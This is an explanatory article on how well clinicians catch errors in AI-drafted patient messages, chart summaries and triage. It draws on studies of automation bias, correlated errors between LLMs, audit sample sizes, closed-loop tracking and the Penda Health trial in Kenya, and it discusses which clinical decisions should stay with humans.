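The assistant also ran in the background of the unassisted consultations, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put forward the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Without this comparison, the AI would have seemed responsible for the whole 55.8%, but a hard case can mislead a doctor and an AI in the same way. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. One of the researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The doctors also had no reference books or search tools, which probably made the assistant look more useful.

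These findings suggest that some of the physicians in Biro's study would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis even without a draft. They don't explain the misspelt medicine name, which the physicians almost certainly copied from the draft.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors copy AI assessments. It compared consultations with and without support from an LLM chatbot, and a statistical classifier could barely tell the two groups' physician notes apart. Diagnoses, tests ordered and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. These results are reassuring about everyday use, but a comparison of averages across all patients can easily miss a few cases in which a doctor adopted a bad suggestion.

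*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians could learn from experience that an AI was wrong. The AI sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not, although all of them were equally sensitive. Physicians treated one patient after another and saw how each responded, which gave them all the information they needed to discover the error, but they struggled to do so. Doctors in an ordinary clinic get much worse feedback. A doctor who sends a patient a faulty reply may hear nothing for weeks, or may hear about an emergency department visit and never connect it to the message.

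### Do warnings and source links help?

A warning can direct a doctor's attention to the cases that need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint, tested this on 72 physicians with AI training. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a percentage and a coloured traffic light. The light's colour depended on the average rating that three LLMs from different families had given the advice. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who did not see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

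The benefit may be smaller for errors ChatGPT makes on its own. The researchers inserted the mistakes in this study by hand, so there was no particular reason for the three other LLMs to share them. If ChatGPT misses something because the case is misleading, the others may miss it too and give the advice a green light, which could make a doctor less suspicious than if there were no light.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) looked at how doctors use source links. 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on their own. They then saw an LLM's answers with passages from guidelines and textbooks, judged whether each passage supported the LLM's answer, and could change their own answers.

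The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, 110 wrong answers became right and 23 right answers became wrong. This is a good result for a hospital that cares about the total number of right answers. It is also better than Biro's result, possibly because the physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's.

The citations did not reliably help physicians catch the AI's errors. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the cited passages supported the LLM, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

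People seem to have been misled by passages that were about the right disease and drug but didn't prove the claims attached to them. The numbers are small, though, and the researchers didn't control which answers had convincing citations, so the physicians may have been less sure of themselves on those questions to begin with. Still, the finding fits other work on explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not cancel the effect.

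A link in a chart summary helps if the clinician opens it and checks the claim against the passage. If the clinician only sees that a link is there, it can make a false statement more convincing.

### How many errors reach patients

The number of faulty drafts that get past a reviewer is the number of drafts, times the share with a harmful error, times the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. If 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a harmful error and reviewers miss 70% of them, 35 reach patients. Other assumptions give these results per 1,000 drafts:

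| Drafts with a harmful error | 30% missed | 50% missed | 70% missed | 90% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 50 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| 100 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

Halving either the AI's error rate or the reviewers' miss rate halves the number of errors that get through. A hospital needs both rates to work out this number, and knowing that a clinician reviews everything isn't enough. Few hospitals are likely to know their reviewers' miss rate, because measuring it means planting errors or having a second person recheck what the first approved.

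The model's error rate and the doctors' miss rate are probably linked. If a better model reduces the errors from 50 to 10 per 1,000 drafts, a doctor who handles 20 drafts a day will see a faulty one about once a week instead of once a day, and may pay less attention as a result. Suppose the miss rate then rises from 70% to 90%. Nine faulty drafts per 1,000 would get through, which is more than the seven at the old miss rate but far fewer than the 35 with the old model. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so starting from 70%, any cut of more than 30% in the number of errors leaves patients better off even if doctors stop checking altogether, provided the remaining errors are no more dangerous than the ones that disappeared. But the hospital may not notice that the human check has nearly stopped working until an update makes the model worse.

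The calculation should include only drafts that clinicians use. In one of the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used about 20% of the drafts, which would be 200 out of 1,000. At the same error rate, ten of these would be faulty, and seven of those would reach patients. The true number could be lower, since a clinician may discard a draft because it looks wrong.

Not every error that gets through causes harm. A pharmacist may query the drug name, or the child's parents may go to hospital anyway. Clinicians also make mistakes in replies they write themselves, so 35 should be compared with the number of harmful errors in 1,000 replies written without AI. There seems to be no good estimate of that number for patient messages.

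### What checking costs

Drafted replies are promoted mainly as a way to save time, but the early evidence that they do is weak. Garcia, Ma and colleagues followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024). According to the review by Hu and colleagues, the time they spent reading, replying to and acting on messages did not change. At UC San Diego, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues compared physicians who had the drafts with others who were waiting for them or didn't have them, in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024). Physicians with drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages.

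A later study at New York University was slightly more favourable. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, it found that drafts cut reply time by about 7%, or roughly 20 seconds, though reviewing and editing them could offset the gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used and saved time inconsistently.

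Many clinicians like the drafts anyway. In Garcia's study, their scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly even though their measured time did not change. Editing may be less tiring than writing from scratch, which would be a real benefit. But only 73 people answered the survey, so it may overstate the benefit, as may Stanford's survey on test-result comments.

Dartmouth's news release goes further than the paper by Seegmiller and colleagues, saying that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves. It describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations on a portal that uses AI to draft replies. But the hospital was not using AI drafts with patients. The researchers produced the drafts for the study, and they did not measure time. They used about 144,000 of the conversations to train models and 700 messages, 100 of them partly artificial, for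 the tests.

The study estimated how much editing the drafts would need. An LLM compared each draft with a clinician's reply to the same message and counted what the clinician would have to delete from the draft and add to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions did best among the well-known commercial models. About 20% of its drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies, and the drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians had written. Together, these figures give an estimated 26% saving in edits.

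When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the estimated saving was 24%, so the best AI's draft was about as useful a starting point as a colleague's. Much of the editing would reflect that doctors write different things to the same patient. A clinician who is busy adjusting a draft to their own taste may have less attention left for errors.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, said that a physician who has to edit 75% of a message may be better off writing it from scratch. He guessed that drafts would need edits to less than 30% of the text to be of substantial benefit. But the amount of editing is an imperfect guide to time, because deleting a paragraph is much faster than writing one. Burdick also said that colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

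### Why careful checking and saving time conflict

Suppose a doctor spends two minutes reading a message and the patient's chart, then two minutes writing the reply. These figures are invented, but the split is plausible. With an AI draft, the two minutes of writing might become one minute of reading and editing. The doctor saves a minute if they still read the message and chart as carefully as before.

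The doctor could save two more minutes by skipping the chart and judging the draft by whether it sounds right, which is tempting because it normally does. But the doctor needs the chart and the message to find out that the child has ketoacidosis or that the woman with nausea might be pregnant. Most of the possible saving in this example comes from dropping the step that catches errors. A manager who sees a clinic's time per message fall from four minutes to one can't tell from that figure how much of the saving came from faster writing and how much from less checking.

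The same holds for other tasks. A summary saves the most time when the clinician doesn't open the chart, and a "normal" label saves the most when the clinician doesn't look at the X-ray. In some studies where AI improved clinicians' work, the work also took longer. The Spanish family doctors' consultations lasted 10.7% longer with the assistant. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer.

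Careful checking also becomes harder to justify as the AI improves. If one extra minute per draft lowered the miss rate from 70% to 20%, reviewing 1,000 drafts would take nearly 17 more hours. With 50 harmful errors among those drafts, reviewers would catch 25 more, which works out to 40 minutes for each extra error caught, and most people would consider that time well spent. With ten errors, they would catch five more, at more than three hours each. A clinician with a full inbox may reasonably decide that this time would do more good elsewhere. Those five patients would then depend on checks that don't rely on the reviewer's vigilance.

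## Which other checks catch errors?

Several checks can catch an error even if the clinician who reviews the output misses it. They act at different times, and none of them finds every kind of error:

| When | Check | What it can find | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Test set labelled by clinicians | Mistakes the AI makes regularly | Rare mistakes, and problems that start after launch |
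| During use | Links to sources | False statements, if the reader opens the link | Omissions |
| During use | Automatic fact checks | Impossible values, and statements the record doesn't support | Omissions, and errors in the record itself |
| During use | Second model | Cases where only one model is wrong | Cases where both make the same mistake |
| After use | Monitoring | Breakdowns, falling accuracy, flags that lead to nothing | Errors that nobody notices or measures |
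| After use | Random audit of unflagged cases | How often the AI misses something | Most of the individual misses |
| After use | Closed-loop tracking | Actions that nobody completed | Results that never entered the tracking list |

### Before use: a labelled test set

A test set is a collection of real cases for which clinicians have worked out the right answers. Developers run the AI on these cases and count its mistakes before launch, while they can still change the prompt or drop the project.

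Good labels take a lot of work. Matheson and colleagues had two experienced abstractors answer every question for their heart registry, so they needed 9,430 answers to get 4,715 agreed ones. The cancer researchers who worked with Sivaraman and colleagues wanted a way to evaluate an LLM's output without so much manual labelling.

One shortcut is to let an AI write the labels. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort 300 messages to an online health service by urgency. Two researchers then reviewed the labels and changed 114 of them (38%). A system that matched the original labels perfectly would therefore have been wrong about those 114 messages.

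Having two people label each case also helps to show whether a low score reflects a weak LLM or a difficult task, which is hard to tell from one label per case. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared LLMs with human raters on several kinds of medical report. On Dutch reports about soft-tissue tumours, the best LLM scored 0.70 out of 1 and the human raters scored 0.68 against one another, so much of the difficulty probably lay in the reports or the definitions. But on one item, the reason for the pathology request, the LLM scored 0.48 and the humans 0.83, which suggests a weakness in the LLM.

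A test set based on the record can't show whether the record is right. *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (2026) describes LLMs that extracted the degree of narrowing in patients' arteries from radiology reports. They agreed almost perfectly with radiologists who had read the same reports, with a kappa of about 0.96 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Their kappa was only 0.41 to 0.45 when compared with angiography, a more direct and invasive test of the arteries. The two comparisons covered different groups of patients, but most of the gap probably comes from the reports themselves, not from how the LLMs read them.

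### During use: automatic fact checks

Ordinary code can reject some wrong answers, such as a date in the future or a physically impossible potassium level. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) compared three small LLMs with human abstractors on 49 ultrasound reports about endometriosis, with 185 items to fill in for each report. The LLMs and the humans tended to make different mistakes. The researchers concluded that automatic validation should catch the mechanical errors and people should review the items that depend on meaning.

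Code like this would accept the potassium level of 4.9 in Mrs Khan's summary because that is a normal value. A source link or a system like VeriFact could expose that error, but neither would find the nurse's note that the summary left out.

An LLM that checks another LLM's work may make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to judge other LLMs' answers to multiple-choice questions. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The effect was often worse for models from the judge's own company. These judges relied on their own answers, so the problem is probably smaller for a judge that has the relevant passages from a patient's record. It still seems sensible to choose a judge from a different company and to check a sample of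 its verdicts by hand.

### When two models agree

A hospital can also give the same case to two models, accept the answer if they agree and send the case to a person if they don't. Zhou and Li simulated this on their 300 messages. The models had to choose between four levels of urgency, and the researchers tried five pairings of four small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Answer both models gave | Share correct across the five pairs |
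|---|---|
| Self-care | 91–98% |
| Routine visit | 54–63% |
| Review by a clinician within 24–48 hours | 24–27% |
| Emergency care | 45–56% |

The pairs disagreed on 32% to 43% of the messages, which would all go to a person.

Agreement on self-care was fairly reliable, but perhaps not enough to close messages unread. The best pair agreed on self-care for 47 messages and was wrong about one, while the worst agreed on 75 and was wrong about seven. That would be roughly 20 to 90 misses per 1,000 messages closed, compared with about 2.5 serious misses per 1,000 cleared X-rays in the NHS silent trial. The rates aren't equivalent, though, because many of the misclassified patients may only have needed a routine appointment.

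When GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B agreed that a message needed urgent review, they were wrong about three-quarters of the time, mostly because of false alarms. They agreed on this answer for 66 messages and were right about 17. GPT-4o-mini failed to recognise ten emergencies in the whole test, so at most ten of the other 49 messages could have been emergencies, and at least 39 were less urgent than both models rated them. One likely reason is that all the models had the same instruction to choose the higher risk when in doubt. This makes a model less likely to recommend self-care and more likely to label a message urgent, so a second model with the same instruction will often repeat the first model's false alarm.

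Zhou and Li suggest that a future system might accept the models' answer when they agree on self-care, with regular audits, but that people should review anything urgent even if the models agree. Newer and larger models may well do better. The correct answers came from two researchers, not clinicians.

### Why shared errors defeat the check

Agreement would be strong evidence if the models made their mistakes independently. If two models each miss 100 of the same 1,000 results that need action, and their misses are independent, they both miss only about ten of the same results and disagree on about 180, which a person then reads. If half of each model's misses are shared, they both miss 50 and disagree on 100. Five times as many errors get through, but the hospital sees fewer disagreements, which can look like an improvement.

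LLMs share many of their errors. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both models with better ones should reduce the number of errors, but the new models may have a larger proportion of their remaining errors in common.

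Having many models vote doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often chose a wrong one because models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

These were exam questions, not charts. Triage is in one respect harder to check by comparing models' answers. A question such as "does this result need action?" has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong will always give the same answer.

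Two models can also agree because neither has the relevant fact. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) makes this point about information on insurers' websites, and argues that agreement can't close a case but that disagreements make a useful list for people to check.

A check that uses different information is likely to be more independent than a second LLM reading the same text. In Stephen Rhodes's case, a rule that checked the NT-proBNP value itself would not have depended on the missing flag.

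### After use: three kinds of monitoring

Shah and colleagues describe how Stanford monitors its ChatEHR automations after launch. Each kind of monitoring answers a different question:

- Does the system run? Software logs how many records each automation processes, how long this takes and how many requests fail. Staff also retrieve the records of some test-set patients again and compare them with the originals. This can reveal that a type of note has stopped arriving, which an error log might not show.
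- Is it accurate? Clinicians mark whether they agree with the output as part of their normal work. Stanford also reruns the test set whenever the supplier updates or withdraws the underlying LLM.
- Does it change care? Stanford tracks what happens next, such as whether a flagged patient gets a referral, and how much chart review the automation saves.

It is important to rerun the test set after a change of model, because results can differ greatly between models. In Stanford's co-management test, the best LLMs found most of the eligible patients, while the weakest missed most of them. Without a rerun, staff might not notice for months that a new model was missing more patients, because those patients would look the same as patients who needed nothing.

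Stanford adds clinicians' feedback to the test sets, which is an easy way to keep them up to date. But these clinicians have already seen the AI's answer, and if they accept a wrong one, the mistake becomes part of the standard for judging the next model.

Feedback on answers to open questions is also scarce. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users leave any, and users can't report errors they don't notice, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence of accuracy. Even some of the automations have no accuracy figures from live use. One that screens for patients who could move to a less intensive site of care went live before Stanford was consistently collecting feedback.

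### Auditing the cases that nobody flagged

Clinicians already review the cases the AI flags. To estimate how many cases it misses, they also have to read a random sample of those it left unflagged or cleared, preferably without knowing the AI's output.

The size of the sample determines how much a clean audit can prove. If the true share of misses is p, the chance of finding none in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if reviewers find no misses among n cleared cases, the 95% upper limit for the miss rate is about 3/n:

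| Cleared cases reviewed, with no misses | Upper limit per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30 |
| 300 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.1 |

Reviewers therefore need to check about 3,000 cases without finding a miss to show that a system misses fewer than one in 1,000. If they find one miss, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and they need to check about 4,700 cases to show the same thing.

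Reviewing 3,000 results at a minute each takes 50 hours. A GP practice that audited ten cleared results every working day would need more than a year to finish, so practices with the same software and rules would do better to pool their audits. They would also have to start again when the rules or the model changed, at least for the results affected.

The formula holds only if reviewers recognise every miss they read. If they recognise only 70%, the limit rises to about 4.3/n, which is 1.4 misses per 1,000 after 3,000 reviews that find none.

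Small test sets can also miss dangerous errors. None of the four best LLMs in Zhou and Li's test rated an emergency as suitable for self-care or a routine visit, but the test included only 26 emergencies. The true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 11%.

An audit also fails to find most of the affected patients. If 10,000 cleared results include ten misses, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about three of them.

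### Closed-loop tracking

Closed-loop tracking follows every patient on its list instead of a sample. For each result that needs action, the software records what should happen, who is responsible and the deadline. After a positive stool test, for example, the GP might have 60 days to make sure the patient has a colonoscopy.

The software then looks in the chart for the colonoscopy report. A referral doesn't prove that the patient had the colonoscopy, because it may not have been sent or the patient may have missed the appointment. Opening the initial test result doesn't guarantee follow-up either, as the VA's laboratory alerts showed. If the report isn't there by the deadline, the software alerts the GP, and then a colleague if the GP doesn't respond. The case closes when the report arrives or a clinician records why the patient isn't having the test.

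Checking a list of results that need follow-up can catch a failure whether a clinician, an AI system or the post caused it, but only if the result is on the list. If results are listed only when the AI flags them, any result it wrongly clears will be left off. A fixed rule that adds every positive stool test would also catch the ones the AI missed.

Stanford's experience suggests that following patients this far is worthwhile. Most patients whom clinicians confirmed as suitable for hospice care got no referral, and Shah and colleagues don't report why. Some may have declined hospice or left hospital first, while others may have been forgotten. If staff had to record a reason before closing each case, Stanford could distinguish between these explanations.

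### The clinician decides first and the AI checks

In most of the arrangements described so far, the AI goes first and the clinician looks for its mistakes. A hospital can also reverse the order, so that the AI checks the clinician's decision for problems before the decision takes effect.

The main advantage of having the AI check a case after the clinician has judged it is that the AI's mistakes can't influence that first judgement. If the AI misses a clinician's error, the patient is normally no worse off than without AI. But a false alert can still lead a clinician to change a correct decision, and clinicians may become less careful if they expect the AI to catch their mistakes. This approach also saves no reading time, because the clinician still does the full review.

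An AI system might have helped Mr Rhodes by pointing out the laboratory's written advice to refer him as the clinician filed his results, provided it read the text and didn't rely on the flag.

### The Penda Health trial

The best evidence for this order of work is a randomised trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, all part of the private network Penda Health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026). The trial covered whole consultations, not chart review or test results in particular, so it is only indirect evidence for those tasks.

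Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, provide most of the care at these clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Between April and July 2025, these officers saw 9,691 trial patients. AI Consult used GPT-4o to check entries in the background as an officer filled in the EHR. It showed a green light if it found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer could follow or ignore the advice.

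WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought that a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated the records of 2,000 consultations. With AI Consult, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. However, the physicians judged the officers' notes, and officers could copy the AI's suggestions into them, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the LLM cost about four US cents per patient.

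The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert. They rated 92% as safe and appropriate and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified only 28% of the time.

### Did patients do better?

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

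After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers found 23% lower odds of treatment failure with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result was not statistically significant. WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures and doesn't mention that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI.

The adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group, and at another only 90 of 675 were. If failures were more common at the clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw figures would make the AI look worse than it was. Adjusting for this is standard practice, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment needs confirmation from another trial.

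The researchers found no serious harm from the tool but say the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Two of them hold stock options in Penda Health. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might do better, but experienced doctors may gain less from a second reader than clinical officers do.

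### Why 139,000 patients?

The researchers designed the Penda trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. A trial's ability to detect them depends mostly on how many bad outcomes it records, not how many patients it includes. By a standard formula, a trial with two equal groups needs about 460 bad outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a 23% fall. The Penda trial recorded 196 treatment failures. At the same failure rate, it would have needed about 22,000 patients to reach 460, or about 33,000 with the researchers' allowance for patients of the same officer tending to have similar outcomes.

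Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. He probably meant a difference in hospital admissions and deaths, although the article mentions treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues write that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events. Only 31 of the 9,347 patients in the analysis went into hospital or died, 14 with AI and 17 without. At that rate, a trial of 139,000 patients would have about 460 hospital admissions or deaths.

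That is about 15 times the size of the Penda trial, which the researchers decided not to extend because of cost and logistics. For most hospitals, the practical alternative is to count the mistakes a second reader catches and the correct decisions it changes to wrong ones, though neither count proves that patients end up healthier.

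## Which decisions should stay with a clinician?

Finding a patient's last potassium result is a task with one right answer, which anyone can check against the chart. Deciding whether to stop a drug because of that result is harder, since it depends on how the patient feels, what else they take and which risks they are willing to accept. AI can do much of the finding and sorting, but that doesn't mean it should make the decision too.

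There are four possible reasons for keeping a decision with a clinician:

- Accuracy: the AI gets it wrong too often.
- Missing information: the AI lacks a fact that a clinician could find out.
- Consent: the patient has a right to choose, and needs someone to explain the options.
- Accountability: somebody has to answer for the decision afterwards.

Better models weaken the case for human review based on accuracy, but not the case based on other reasons, such as consent. A hospital that requires review because its AI makes mistakes should expect to reconsider that requirement with every new model.

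### A mildly raised liver test

Mr Novak is an invented patient of 58. Ten weeks ago he started a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and his GP ordered a routine blood test to check his liver. His level of ALT, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged liver cells, is 68, up from 31 a year ago. The laboratory's upper limit is 40. Since retiring in the spring, he has drunk about a bottle of wine a night. He has told nobody at the practice, and the alcohol field in his chart is blank. His wife died in hospital last year, and he doesn't want to go near one.

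To prepare this case, a good AI system would find last year's value, notice that the rise followed the new drug, and look up the guidance. Under British guidelines, patients can generally stay on a statin while their ALT is below three times the upper limit, which for Mr Novak would be 120. The AI might give the result a low priority and draft a message saying that his liver test is slightly raised, that this can happen with his new tablets, and that he should keep taking them and repeat the test in three months.

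Nothing in the draft contradicts the chart or the guideline, so it would probably pass both an automatic fact check and a review by a second model given the same chart.

Suppose the GP phones him instead. She asks how retirement is going, and then how much he drinks. His answer comes to almost 70 UK units a week, nearly five times the recommended maximum of 14. British guidelines recommend a liver scan for men who have drunk more than 50 units a week for several months. The scan measures stiffness, which is a sign of scarring, and often requires a hospital visit. The GP explains that scarring can go unnoticed until it is advanced. Mr Novak still refuses to go to hospital, but he accepts help to cut down, agrees to more blood tests and says he would have the scan at a community clinic.

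The patient stays on the statin, so the AI was right about the drug, but it would still have left his drinking undiscovered for at least three more months. Adding "no alcohol history on record" to the draft might have helped, because it would have prompted the GP to ask. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily have helped.

The GP's review could also have gone wrong. She had 60 results in her inbox and might have approved the draft, or Mr Novak might have told her that he hardly drinks.

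### Six decisions and the reasons for reserving them

The reasons in this table are judgements, and several decisions have more than one:

| Decision | Main reason | What a better model would change |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing an abnormal result | Missing information, partly accuracy | Fewer misread results, but the same gaps in the chart |
| Choosing between watchful waiting and further tests | Consent, partly accuracy | Better estimates of each risk |
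| Acting on facts missing from the record | Missing information | Little, unless someone collects the facts |
| Weighing the patient's wishes | Consent | Nothing |
| Giving serious news | Consent and accountability | Perhaps clearer wording |
| Setting criteria and thresholds | Accountability | Better estimates of what each threshold would miss |

**Dismissing an abnormal result.** When a practice lets software file selected abnormal results, a clinician has decided in advance to dismiss them. A rule that files any ALT below 120 in people on statins would be reasonable for most of them but wrong for Mr Novak. As models get better at reading charts, part of the case for human review will weaken. The rest depends on whether a clinician would find out something the AI has no data on. If the clinician only glances at the same chart, it is hard to see what the review adds.

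**Choosing between waiting and testing.** Accuracy is already a fairly weak reason to reserve choices that follow a guideline for clinicians. In the German test of follow-up scans, GPT-4o's timing was potentially harmful no more often than the two radiologists'. AI can also help clinicians who make the choice themselves. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five written cases about managing patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. But waiting and testing carry different risks. A scan might find scarring early enough to treat, or it might lead to an anxious month and a biopsy that finds nothing, and only Mr Novak can say how much he minds each of these.

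**Acting on facts missing from the record.** An AI system could ask patients for missing facts, for example by texting Mr Novak a questionnaire about alcohol. That would help, but current LLMs seem to use facts from a conversation much less well than facts in a completed record. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on sorting emergency patients into five levels of urgency. Given completed records, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 for agreement with the correct level, where 1 is perfect agreement.

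The researchers then gave the models conversations between a nurse and a patient, a few lines at a time, and let them commit to an answer at any point. On 50 of these conversations, the best model scored 0.295, while three expert clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94. The models' answers depended mostly on the first few lines, where the patient says what is wrong. The models could pick out warning signs from later lines but didn't use them properly. Reasoning modes, which let a model work through a problem before it answers, did not fix this in a separate test on a larger set of simulated conversations.

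An LLM wrote the 50 conversations, and the clinicians' scores were so high that the cases may have been clearer than real ones. Sorting emergency patients also differs from following up a blood test. But the weakness would matter for Mr Novak, because a chatbot that starts from "raised liver test, new statin" might still attribute the result to the statin after being told about the wine.

**Weighing the patient's wishes.** This decision belongs to the patient. The clinician should explain the options, check that the patient has understood them and notice when a refusal comes from fear or a misunderstanding. Patients may also have wishes about the AI itself. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients should, where feasible, be able to decline AI involvement, question its recommendations and reach a human reviewer. It adds that a right to refuse means little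 without a reasonable alternative. If patients can get a quick result only through a practice's AI, few will feel free to refuse it. Others might be happy to let software close their normal results, so respecting patients' wishes doesn't always mean more human involvement.

**Giving serious news** fits the four reasons less neatly, and the evidence is thin. Many American patients already see such news online first, and an LLM may well word it more clearly than a tired doctor. But a patient who learns that a scan suggests cancer will ask whether the doctor is sure, and then has to make several decisions that require consent. Somebody has to answer, judge how much the patient can take in that day, and remain responsible for what happens next.

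**Setting criteria and thresholds** should stay with a clinician because mistakes at this stage affect every patient and can be invisible to the people using the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives an example from Obermeyer and colleagues, who audited a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending on a patient as a measure of how ill they were. American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In the researchers' simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

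The algorithm accurately did what its developers had designed it to do, so a more accurate version would have had the same fault. Thresholds raise a similar problem, because a model can estimate how many abnormal X-rays a hospital would miss at each one, but someone has to decide how many missed patients are acceptable in return for the time saved. Clinicians are well placed to decide this because they know what happens to those patients, although patients and managers also have a stake in the decision.

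Accountability does not require someone to read every case. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to identify who answers for an important AI-assisted decision and have a human meaningfully reconsider it. A named clinician who set a filing rule and audits it could meet that standard, and could have less trouble explaining an individual result than a clinician who signed off 200 in half an hour.

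### Should a clinician approve every output?

Most current frameworks for medical AI rely on a clinician to supervise, validate and sign off the output, according to Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors in legal and disciplinary cases. Patients seem to want this. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients thought an endoscopist (a doctor who examines the gut with a camera) needed to oversee the AI. A survey of patients' views can't show whether oversight catches errors.

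The best clinical evidence for keeping humans involved is probably the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported or standard reading. Radiologists still made the final decision. With AI, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). So radiologists can make the final decision and still save a lot of time, at least when the AI marks a spot on an image that they can check at a glance. Checking a written summary or a treatment recommendation takes longer.

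Critics think a clinician's approval often gives false comfort. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against relying on clinicians' watchfulness to make AI safe. According to AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, clinicians may become less vigilant when a system is rarely wrong. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to cursory approval. These arguments rest largely on experience and earlier research, but they also have experimental support. In Biro's study, for example, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

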